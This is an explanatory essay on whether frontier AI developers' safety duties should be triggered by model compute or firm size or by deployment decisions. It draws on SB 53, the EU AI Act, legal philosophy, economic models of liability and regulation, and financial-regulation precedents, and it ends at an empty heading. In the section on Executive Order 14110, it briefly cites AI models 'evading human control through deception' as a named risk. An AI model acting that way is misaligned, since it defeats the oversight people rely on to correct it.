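# Whether AI Developers' Safety Duties Should Attach to Model Type or Size, or to Specific Deployment Decisions

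## What it means for a duty to attach to a developer or to a decision

A safety duty is an obligation to take care that one's activities do not harm other people. A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) can acquire this duty in two ways. The law may impose it because the company belongs to a class, such as the makers of very large models, and the company then owes the duty regardless of its current activities. Or the duty may arise from something the company does, such as offering a particular model for sale. Recent rules in California and the European Union use both methods. Ordinary negligence law, which is based on conduct, also applies.

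### Frontier models and how they come into use

Most of the debate concerns *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model is software that has learned patterns from a large body of data and can do many kinds of task, from writing code to summarising text. "Frontier" can mean either the moving edge of what AI can do or everything above a fixed level of risk, a distinction Toner and Fist drew after a series of policy workshops in Washington. In the second sense, a model stays in the category however far the field advances. Toner and Fist thought the first sense more workable for regulation. But a statute needs a test that companies and officials can apply, as Charlie Bullock and colleagues stress in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024). US lawmakers have mostly used *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations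 that go into training a model, with a threshold of 10^26. Because ordinary models eventually cross a fixed threshold, this definition moves closer to the second sense over time.

Few firms build such models. The computing power, data and staff for a leading system now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of such firms in the US at five to ten. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the best known. The *International AI Safety Report* also gives as examples language models from Mistral in France and from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

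The same report divides the making of a system into six stages, and different firms sometimes carry out different stages. The developer collects and cleans data, then pre-trains a model on it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, the developer refines this base model by training it on chosen examples or rewarding good outputs, and alternates this with tests until the results meet its specification. Engineers then build the model into a system. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. The fifth stage is deployment, and the last is monitoring and updating, which can involve more training of a model that people are already using.

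Developers test a model throughout post-training, and often use it during that time too. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use during late-stage training, and OpenAI had GPT-4 available in-house for six months before its public release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites both as cases of *internal deployment*, in which a developer makes a model available for use within the firm itself. Internal deployment may last a few weeks or the model's whole life. A duty that begins at public release therefore does not cover what the firm does with the model beforehand, and never begins if the firm never releases the model.

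Laws differ on whether internal use counts as deployment. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, and excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. It covers internal use in separate provisions. Charlotte Stix and colleagues, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), found that in most cases "deploy" can be read more broadly than public or commercial release. The broad reading is more useful for comparing duties. Under it, a *deployment decision* is any choice by which a developer puts a model to use: releasing it, publishing its weights (the numerical parameters needed to run it), using it inside the firm, or changing who has access to it and under what safeguards.

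### The parts of a duty

Every duty has a bearer, a trigger, a content, a standard of care and some means of enforcement. When a driver turns across a cycle lane, the driver is the bearer and the turn is the trigger, the fact that brings the duty into force. The content is to look, signal and give way. The standard of care is how well the driver must do this, which here means as carefully as a reasonable driver would. A driver who looked properly and still hit a cyclist riding without lights may have met that standard. The cyclist can enforce the duty by suing, and the police can enforce it by issuing a fine. Once the car is in the garage, the driver has no turn to make and so no duty to look out for cyclists.

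A licensed bank must hold capital, keep records and open its books to supervisors even on a day when it lends nothing. Size can add to these duties. A US bank with $250 billion or more in consolidated assets counts as systemically important and comes under closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, which need not show that the bank has done anything risky. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the $250 billion threshold to explain what a regulatory threshold does.

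The bank's duties are *status-based* because it owes them as a member of a defined class, while the driver's duty is *conduct-based* because it arises from a particular act, whoever performs it. The distinction is imperfect, since a status usually begins with some act. The bank applied for its licence, and a company becomes a "frontier developer" under SB 53 by training a frontier model or starting to train one. The practical difference is what the company owes while it is neither training nor releasing anything.

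SB 53's central duty has the same parts as the driver's. Its bearer is a "large frontier developer". The trigger is the amount of compute that went into a model, together with the company's revenue. The content is to write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document that sets out how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and to review it at least once a year. The standard is odd because the company partly writes it. Failing to comply with its own framework is a violation, even if the company made a reasonable effort to comply. The Act does excuse misleading statements about risk if they were reasonable and made in good faith. The duty is enforced by a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

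Two laws can share most of these parts and still affect a company very differently. Much of the argument about "regulating models" or "regulating companies" is only about the trigger.

### Three triggers and two contents

The phrase "model type or size" conflates triggers based on the model, such as its training compute, with triggers based on the firm, such as its revenue, headcount or research budget. *The California Report* distinguishes four kinds of trigger, of which only the first concerns the firm: properties of the developer, the cost of building the model, properties of the model itself (such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities), and the model's impact, which might be measured by its number of commercial users.

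The size of a model need not match the size of the firm that trains it. Under SB 53, a start-up with almost no revenue that raised enough money to train one model above the compute threshold would be a frontier developer, with the lighter set of duties. It would become a *large* frontier developer only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A conglomerate that trained only models below the threshold would be neither, whatever its revenue.

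A third possible trigger is a decision to release a model, use it in-house, or give it new tools. A decision trigger produces conduct-based duties, whereas model and firm triggers produce status-based duties because they put a company into a class.

The test for which developers a law covers does not determine what the law then requires of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour triggers based on the firm, describe a hybrid. A statute could apply to any developer that has trained at least one model above a compute threshold, and then regulate the whole company, including matters that have little to do with that model, such as how it vets staff who might sabotage its systems or how it guards secret algorithms. They consider this a sensible compromise, though it keeps the weaknesses of a compute test. A statute could also do the reverse and apply a rule about a single event to firms above a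 certain size.

A duty can require a *standing procedure*, which the company keeps up continuously or at intervals, or it can concern a *particular act*, which the company must perform or refrain from on a given occasion. Combining these two types of content with the three triggers gives six kinds of duty. SB 53 contains examples of two kinds, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal contains an example of a third. A fourth is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models; *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) summarises the code's rules for signatories. The other two are in bills in the US Congress. One bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would create a compulsory evaluation programme for models above a compute threshold. The other is the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, whose requirements rise with the size of the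 developer, according to the announcement by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The detail below is from the bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), on Representative Lori Trahan's website.

| Trigger | Content: a standing procedure | Content: a particular act |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A company that has trained a model above the compute line must keep its risk staff informed of their whistleblower rights (SB 53) | A developer may not deploy a model above the compute line unless it is complying with the evaluation programme (bill in Biometric Update) |
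| Firm | A licensed outside body reviews a very large developer's safety framework and governance (FRONTIER Act) | A developer that spends above a set amount must disclose a major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability (Ball and Ramakrishnan) |
| Decision | A developer about to place a model on the market must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before, then review it every 12 months (EU Code, in *Global AI Governance Overview*) | A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report by the time of release (SB 53) |

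The grid classifies individual duties rather than whole laws, so SB 53 could appear in more cells than the table shows. Its transparency report requirement depends on both the decision and the developer. The decision to release a model triggers the duty, but only frontier developers must publish the report, and large ones must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. Two companies that release similar models may therefore have to publish different documents.

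A ban on deploying a covered model resembles a duty to report on deploying one, but the two differ in what happens before release. Under the bill that Biometric Update described, meeting the compute threshold is enough to bring a developer into the programme, and officials can ask the developer for code, training data and model weights. Under SB 53, no transparency report is due until the developer chooses to release the model.

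Some powers do not fit the grid well. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). The duty to stop applies only to frontier developers, but the government's finding triggers it.

### Who can enforce a duty, and whose decision it concerns

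A *regulatory* duty comes from a statute or from rules made under one, and a public body enforces it, often before anyone is harmed. A *tort* duty comes mostly from judge-made law, and the injured person enforces it by suing for compensation. The most important tort for AI developers is negligence, in which the claimant must show, roughly, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury.

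SB 53 is regulatory in this sense. Only California's Attorney General can sue for its civil penalties, so a person injured by a frontier model has no claim to them, although a whistleblower who suffers retaliation can sue under the Act. Most injuries would also fall far short of what the Act defines as a catastrophic risk, in which one incident kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. A negligence claim needs only one injured person. SB 53 states that its duties are cumulative with those under other law and do not limit existing rights or remedies, so a developer could publish every document the Act requires and still lose a negligence case over the model those documents describe.

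Legislators can also mix the two. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required frontier developers to take "reasonable care", a term from tort law, to avoid "critical harms", and let the Attorney General seek damages if they failed. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open whether this would have created a new duty or only spelled out one that developers already owed.

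A developer's decision to deploy a model is also distinct from a customer's use of it. Suppose a developer sells online access to its model, and a retailer uses it to build a customer-service chatbot. The developer decided to offer the model and chose its filters, while the retailer decided to connect the chatbot to customers' accounts and let it issue refunds. If the refunds go to fraudsters, an investigator would want to know which of those choices was careless, and the model's size is unlikely to help much in finding out.

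Under *use-based regulation*, the customer's purpose triggers the duty. Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators were considering until March 2025, would have required both developers and corporate users to have risk management plans for AI systems that materially affect a person's access to a job or to services such as banking and insurance. The EU AI Act also has separate rules for developers and users. Developers of general-purpose models must document training and testing and pass information to the businesses that adapt the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that these developers need not, and probably cannot, predict how the risks of a bank using the model in Frankfurt will differ from those of a bank using it in London. The EU Act defines the "deployer" as the person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, so the bank is the deployer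 in this example, even though the developer decided to put the model on the market.

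## The reasons for duties based on status and duties based on conduct

A licensed bank and a driver turning across a cycle lane are both responsible for other people's safety, but in different senses of "responsible". The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished these senses in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968).

### Responsibility for a role and for an act

Hart's example is a ship's captain, who is responsible for the passengers and crew for as long as he commands the ship. If he gets drunk and wrecks it, he is also responsible for the loss. Hart called the first kind *role-responsibility*, meaning that a person who holds "a distinctive place or office in a social organization" has the duties that go with it. Saying that the captain is responsible for the loss can mean that he caused it, or that the law may punish him or make him pay. The philosopher Karin Boxer, in *Hart’s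 Senses of ‘Responsibility’*, lists four senses: role, causal, liability and capacity. Capacity is the ability to understand and control what one does.

A status-based duty is a role-responsibility in Hart's sense. Hart thought that people reserve the word "responsibilities" for the broader duties of a role, which need attention over a long period, rather than a simple duty to do one thing on one occasion. This is close to the difference between a standing procedure and a particular act. He also used "role" loosely enough to cover a friend who agrees to look after the food on a climbing trip. In this sense, a developer that publishes a safety framework and promises to follow it has taken on a role, even where no statute applies.

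Suppose a firm keeps its model's weights secret, so that nobody outside can examine the model. Under Hart's account of role-responsibility, this secrecy alone does not give the firm a duty, because somebody still has to attach duties to the firm's position. The account explains how a status-based duty works but does not settle how to define the role, which a legislator could do by compute, revenue or sole access to a model. Responsibility for an act covers the firm once a release has hurt someone, but the injured person then needs the firm's own records to show that the release was careless.

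Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) offers a reason for choosing one duty-bearer over another. Goodin argues that even our special duties to family, colleagues and friends arise because they are vulnerable to our choices. The blog post *The Vulnerability Principle* states his principle as the claim that people "acquire special responsibilities to protect the interests of others" to the extent that the others depend on their choices and actions. Strangers can be just as dependent as friends, although most people assume that they owe strangers only what is left over after those closer to them. Another post on the blog, *Professional Responsibilities*, applies the idea to doctors, lawyers and teachers, whose duties often include doing their clients good as well as avoiding harm.

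For Goodin, sole access is itself a reason for a duty. If only the developer can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, everyone the pathogen might infect depends on the developer to run the test. The duty begins when the model can do harm, which may be well before release, and does not depend on the developer's revenue. It also changes as control changes, so a government institute that gains access to the model takes on part of the responsibility. If the developer publishes the weights, many people can inspect the model, but the developer can no longer withdraw it. The decision to publish is therefore the developer's last chance to protect the public by holding the model back.

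Vulnerability is a matter of degree, however, and a statute needs a threshold. Many parties could also help protect the public, including the cloud company that could cut off the computing power and the government that could forbid the release. A developer might also avoid responsibility by not testing its model and so never learning that it is dangerous. Goodin's argument covers this case because the public is also vulnerable to the developer's choice not to test, but a law that required proof of what the developer knew would not cover it. His argument supports a continuing duty, like one based on status, but it supports using compute and revenue only as rough signs of who controls a dangerous system.

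### Regulation in advance or liability afterwards

Economists start from the costs of accidents and of preventing them. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compares lawsuits after an injury with safety rules that officials enforce in advance. He argues that the choice between them should depend on four factors: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and how much each system costs to run.

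The choice between regulation and liability is related to, but distinct from, the choice between status and conduct. A regulator can enforce a conduct-based duty in advance, for instance by checking each model before release. But a regulator needs to know whom to watch, and basing duties on status gives it a list of developers. A court hearing a claim afterwards doesn't need a list, because the claimant names the defendant.

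Liability has the advantage when companies know more than officials about their own risks, because each company can match its precautions to its own case. Frontier developers know more than officials because they hold the weights, the training data and the test results. Yet they are often unsure what a new model can do, and officials may know things that developers do not, such as which hostile groups are looking for help with a weapon. Superior knowledge is therefore a weaker reason to prefer liability for an AI developer than for, say, a haulage firm.

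Developers' limited ability to pay damages is a reason to use regulation to prevent the worst harms. Suppose a developer has assets of $20 billion, an accident would do $200 billion of damage, and the victims have a 50% chance of bringing a successful claim. The developer then expects to pay at most $10 billion, a twentieth of the damage, and has too little reason to prevent the accident. A company with fewer assets would expect to pay even less. Laws that exempt developers with low revenue therefore exempt the firms that lawsuits deter least. The exemption makes sense only if small firms' models are also less dangerous, or if compliance would cost those firms too much.

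A developer might also never be sued. If criminals use a model to write malicious software, the victims may never find out which model it was. Logs can help if the criminals used the developer's online service, but there may be no logs if they ran published weights on their own machines. A person who follows a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is much more likely to be able to identify the developer.

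Liability costs less to administer than regulation because regulators spend money checking companies that never hurt anyone, while courts examine a company's conduct only after harm. Shavell presents a simple model of this difference in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012), and adds that courts should therefore examine conduct in more detail than regulators do. The saving is modest for frontier AI because a regulator would have few developers to check.

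Together, the factors favour regulation for rare disasters that would bankrupt the developer or could not be traced to whoever caused them, and liability for ordinary injuries to identifiable people. Shavell makes a similar distinction between serious hazards to health or the environment and typical torts.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) expresses the trade-off mathematically. A company spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. The socially optimal x minimises the total cost, x + p(x)h. A company with assets y and a probability q of facing suit instead minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. It takes too little care whenever q is below 1 or h is above y. It takes more care as h rises, but only until h reaches y.

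The regulator in Shavell's model cannot see the risk each company poses. It knows only how risk varies across companies, so it sets one standard for all of them, at the level of care that would suit a company posing the average risk. Safer companies then spend too much on care and riskier ones too little. Shavell finds that regulation works better than liability if companies have too little to lose from lawsuits, or if their risks are similar enough for one standard to suit them all.

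That second condition bears directly on status-based duties. A good threshold groups companies with similar risks. The more their risks differ, the more a uniform duty will require unnecessary precautions from the safer companies and too few from the riskier ones. SB 53 avoids some of this problem by having developers write their own frameworks, but this also lets each developer decide how demanding its framework will be.

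Shavell's model also gives a reason to use both methods. The best regulatory standard is then lower than it would be under regulation alone, because the threat of liability leads the riskier companies to do more than the standard requires. But if lawsuits are very weak, no company exceeds the standard, and liability adds nothing. In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the harm that the companies do not, so it can correct for companies that underestimate the danger. Another difficulty in applying the model to frontier AI is that neither the companies nor the regulator may know how large the harm would be, which is why Ball and Ramakrishnan would have regulation begin by gathering evidence.

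### Rules and standards

Lawmakers also have to decide how much of a duty to spell out in advance. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes a rule, whose content lawmakers settle before anyone acts, from a standard, whose content a court settles afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work to use, because drivers don't have to guess what a court would think reasonable and the court doesn't have to work it out in every case. A rule is therefore worth writing when many people will do much the same thing many times.

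Few companies release frontier models, and each release differs from the last. By Kaplow's reasoning, this favours standards, since a detailed rule about safe release might apply to only a handful of decisions before it went out of date. But standards become clearer as courts decide cases, and there may be very few cases about catastrophic harm. A developer could go years without knowing what "reasonable care" requires. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, add that when courts make errors, the risk of unpredictable lawsuits discourages companies from useful activity, so safety requirements set in advance can encourage innovation.

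A duty can have a rule for its trigger and a standard for its content, as SB 1047 did with its compute trigger and duty of reasonable care. A compute trigger catches some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. Kaplow treats such errors as a matter of how simple a law is, separately from whether lawmakers fix its content in advance. Congress could write a more complex rule that combined compute with test scores and the tools a model can use. That rule might misclassify fewer models, but developers and officials would have more to argue about when deciding whether it covered a particular model.

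### The same dispute in finance

Financial regulators have argued for years about *entity-based* and *activity-based* rules, and Ball and Ramakrishnan cite finance and insurance as precedents for regulating AI companies as a whole. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev 2022), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, defines both terms. An activity-based rule applies to a single activity. For example, an operational standard for payments is the same whatever else the provider does. An entity-based rule constrains a combination of activities within a firm. A bank's minimum capital requirement is entity-based because it depends on the riskiness of the bank's assets as a whole.

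This distinction concerns what a rule constrains, which can differ from what triggers the rule. A cap on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house is activity-based under this distinction, even if only banks have to obey it. SB 53's transparency report requirement is activity-based in the same sense.

Borio and colleagues think the better kind of rule depends on the danger. Activity-based rules work best when the danger is the disruption of an activity and regulators can deal with it in isolation. Entity-based rules work best when the danger is that a firm will fail because of how it combines activities. For example, taking deposits that customers can withdraw at any time is fairly safe on its own, and so is making 25-year loans, but a bank that funds the loans with the deposits can collapse in a day.

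Borio and colleagues would start with activity-based rules for technology companies that offer payments, then add rules for the whole firm, because the failure of a company that provides so many services could do widespread damage. They suggest such a company may need to put its financial business into separate legal entities. An earlier BIS paper, *Fintech regulation* (2021), also argued for more entity-based rules for these companies, in areas such as competition. Borio and colleagues argue that activity-based rules need not treat all competitors alike, contrary to common belief. In their view, if one company handles most of a country's payments, a rule meant to protect the whole system should be stricter for that company.

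Rules based on status and rules based on conduct each leave a gap. A diagram by IMF staff (2014) plots types of firm against types of activity. If a rule covers only one type of firm, an activity can move to another type of firm, where the regulator can't see it. If a rule covers only one activity, firms can take up another. An AI law that covered only large developers would miss a dangerous model that a small company made by adapting someone else's, and one that covered only public release would miss internal deployment.

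US policymakers have changed their minds several times about which gap worries them more. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council could designate a nonbank company for supervision by the Federal Reserve if the company's distress could threaten the financial system. It designated the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and General Electric's finance arm, GE Capital.

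MetLife sued, and in March 2016 federal judge Rosemary Collyer struck down its designation in *MetLife v. FSOC*. The Council had said in its guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. Collyer found that the Council had departed from this guidance without saying so, and had assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. She also faulted the Council for not estimating the losses that other firms would suffer, and for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018, and by the end of that year none of the four companies was still designated.

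In December 2019 the Council adopted guidance that prioritized addressing risky activities over designating individual companies. It would designate a company only if other regulators' rules for the activity fell short, and only after assessing the company's likelihood of distress and weighing costs against benefits. In November 2023 the Council removed this priority and the requirements to assess distress and weigh costs against benefits. In December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the Council would shift its emphasis again, towards finding regulations that hold back economic growth.

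The activity-based approach always had a practical weakness, because the Council can recommend that its member agencies regulate an activity but cannot require them to. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk*, the Council had made such a recommendation only once, in 2012, when it asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to reform money market funds. The reforms followed in 2014.

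An AI developer could also make MetLife's argument about likelihood. An official designating a developer would have to decide whether to show that the developer was likely to cause a disaster, or only that a disaster would be very bad if it happened. A numerical threshold in a statute mostly avoids this dispute, because the legislature has already decided which developers to cover and a developer can contest only whether it meets the threshold. In return, the legislature gives up some precision and cannot easily respond when the threshold no longer covers the right companies.

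Finance is a poor guide in other respects. Regulators focus on the whole bank largely because its failure is the danger. An AI developer could cause a catastrophe while profitable, and its bankruptcy might harm only its investors and customers. The main argument of Borio and colleagues for entity-based rules therefore does not apply to AI developers. A weaker version does, because some safety measures protect all of a developer's models. For example, poor security could let thieves steal the weights of every model, and rules about each release would not fix that.

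Capital requirements also have no close equivalent in AI. A bank's capital absorbs losses, and regulators can calculate it from accounts that follow common rules, whereas training compute absorbs no losses and is at best an indirect measure of safety. Leaving the regulated class also works differently. Regulators removed GE Capital's designation in 2016 after it sold most of its lending business. A developer can delete a model trained above a compute threshold, but other people may still have copies of the weights, which rules for the developer cannot control.

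### A worked comparison of error costs

The following figures are invented. Suppose that developers make 40 models, of which 5 are dangerous. Guarding a model costs 2 units and prevents all harm from it. Each unguarded dangerous model causes harm costing 30 units. With no duties and no precautions, the total cost is 5 × 30 = 150 units.

A compute threshold covers 12 of the models, including 4 of the 5 dangerous ones, and every covered developer complies. Compliance costs 2 per model, or 24 for all 12, of which 16 is wasted on the 8 harmless models. The dangerous model below the threshold causes harm of 30, so compliance and harm together come to 54.

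A conduct-based duty requires precautions only from the developers of the 5 dangerous models. If a share c of them comply, the cost is:

5 × 2 × c + 5 × 30 × (1 − c) = 150 − 140c

This is less than 54 when c is greater than 96/140, or about 69%. If each dangerous model has a different developer, at least four of the five must comply. The total cost is 66 if three comply and 38 if four do.

The break-even figure depends on the assumptions, and the table changes them one at a time.

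| Change to the example | Cost with the threshold | Compliance above which the conduct-based duty is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 69% |
| An unguarded dangerous model costs 100 | 124 | 77% |
| The threshold catches all 5 dangerous models | 24 | 90% |
| The threshold catches only 2 of them | 114 | 26% |
| Guarding a model costs 5 | 90 | 48% |
| To find the dangerous models, all 40 developers must spend 0.5 each on tests, but only under the conduct-based duty | 54 | 83% |

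The accuracy of the threshold and the cost of finding out which models are dangerous both matter a great deal, but the original example leaves out that cost. If each test cost more than 1.1, the conduct-based duty would be more expensive than the threshold even with perfect compliance, because the tests would cost more than 44 in total and precautions would add another 10.

The example's assumption that every covered developer complies also favours the threshold. If only a share c of them comply, the threshold costs 150 − 96c, and the conduct-based duty is cheaper at every equal rate of compliance above zero. The threshold is therefore better in this example only if developers comply with it more often than with the conduct-based duty. That is plausible, because a regulator can check 12 known models before anything goes wrong. If the developer of a dangerous model faces only a possible lawsuit,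 it will compare the 2 units that precautions cost with the damages it expects to pay. If it could pay no more than 10 and thinks a claim has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, it expects to pay 1 and will skip the precautions.

A legislature could also impose both duties, so that the conduct-based duty covers the dangerous model that the threshold misses. The cost is then 54 − 28c. At 69% compliance with the conduct-based duty, either duty alone costs about 54, while both together cost about 35. Imposing both is cheapest until compliance passes about 86%. Above that rate, the conduct-based duty alone is cheaper because it does not require anyone to guard the 8 harmless models.

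## Thresholds that attach duties to a model

The error-cost example assumed that a threshold would catch four of the five dangerous models. The share a real threshold would catch depends largely on how well training compute predicts danger. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit developers use to count arithmetic), a tenth of the US figure of 10^26.

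### Estimating a model's training compute

A developer can estimate the training compute C of a language model with one multiplication:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. To predict a token, the model performs about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about 4 more. The formula suits a *dense* model, which uses all its parameters on every token.

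Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model is above the EU line and below the US one. It would pass the EU line after about 4.2 trillion training tokens, and would need about 42 trillion to pass the US one. The developer chooses the model's size and the amount of training data before training starts, so it can work out in advance which laws will apply. Meta's Llama 3 405B is a real model of about this size, and the Austrian regulator RTR puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25, according to Digital Magazin's *Neu*.

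The developer could then train a smaller "student" model on this model's outputs, a technique called *distillation* that can pass on much of the larger model's ability. A 30-billion-parameter student trained on the same number of tokens would need only 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

The number of parameters is a worse guide than compute. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and their training compute depends on the number used, not the total. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token would need 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, about an eighth of what the 400-billion-parameter model needs.

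### Where the US figure came from

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order's main definition of a "dual-use foundation model" did not mention compute. It covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to perform well at them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes the order's three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

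A company could argue for a long time about whether its model met that description. The order therefore told the Department of Commerce to write a technical definition for the order's reporting requirements. Until Commerce did so, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies that were developing such models, or had shown that they intended to, had to report to the government.

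President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but its compute threshold remains in use. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, note that the US Bureau of Industry and Security used it that year in a rule on exporting model weights. California's legislators had already used it in SB 1047, and they used it again in SB 53, where it helps determine which companies must publish safety information and protect whistleblowers. The order had used it as a temporary test of which companies should report to the government.

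Congress could make a statutory threshold easier to change by writing a general definition and letting an agency set the number, but regulations are easier to challenge in court than statutes. US courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, which makes it legally riskier for an agency to revise the number.

### How the EU classifies a model

The EU AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. The provider (roughly, the developer) of a general-purpose model must document it and comply with copyright law. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as the rough threshold for this tier. Providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks, test the model adversarially, secure it and report serious incidents.

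In the EU, a model enters the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Crossing that threshold only shifts the burden of proof, and a model below it can still qualify, whereas in US law the compute figure determines whether a model is a frontier model.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. A provider usually knows from its training plan that a model will meet the condition, so the two weeks for the 400-billion-parameter model could start before training does. The European Commission's *Article 52* also allows the Commission to designate a model that it discovers without being notified.

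With the notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The argument must concern the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If the Commission finds the argument too weakly supported, the model stays in the upper tier.

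Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory notes, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition gives some providers a promising argument for rebuttal. The compute threshold is fixed, but the capabilities needed to meet the definition rise as the field advances, so a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP might have met it in 2023 and fallen well behind by 2026. Providers could therefore use rebuttal to free older, weaker models from the duties one at a time, although the word "exceptionally" suggests that legislators did not expect this to be routine.

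The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. It must consider the criteria in an annex to the Act, which include the model's parameters, training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and reach. Under the version of the annex that Mishcon de Reya publishes, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. This criterion could cover the distilled model, but only after it had become popular.

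A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation once six months have passed, if it has new and detailed reasons. It must wait another six months after each refusal before asking again. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the upper tier and keep it up to date.

Finally, the Commission can change the threshold itself through a *delegated act*, which amends parts of a law without passing a new one. Article 51 requires it to do this "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware, but the Commission has to judge when a change is necessary.

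### The EU threshold in 2026

The Commission had not used this power by 27 July 2026, the date of its latest consolidated text of the Act, so the threshold remained at 10^25. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing the news service MLex, reports that an internal note from early that year listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities. The same note listed the systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside, perhaps only for that year. This is odd because the Commission would need those criteria to cover dangerous models below the threshold.

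In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, despite calls from experts and EU governments to do so. Observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. Bertuzzi presents the choice as keeping up with the market or giving companies predictable law. A developer planning a year-long project wants to know which duties will apply at the end of it, and changing the threshold every few months would remove much of the advantage of using compute.

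The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, restrict or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with providers as the Commission's "first tool of choice".

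Formal requests for information followed within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first to 24 August, whereas Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests concern how well providers perform their duties, not whether they have classified their models correctly.

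Officials have so far relied on providers' own declarations about compute. In November 2026 a group of civil-society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament pointed out in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on such declarations. They called for the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A provider that underestimated its compute by a third could report a figure just below the threshold when the true figure was 1.4 × 10^25, and an official without access to its records would have trouble noticing.

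### How many models the thresholds will cover

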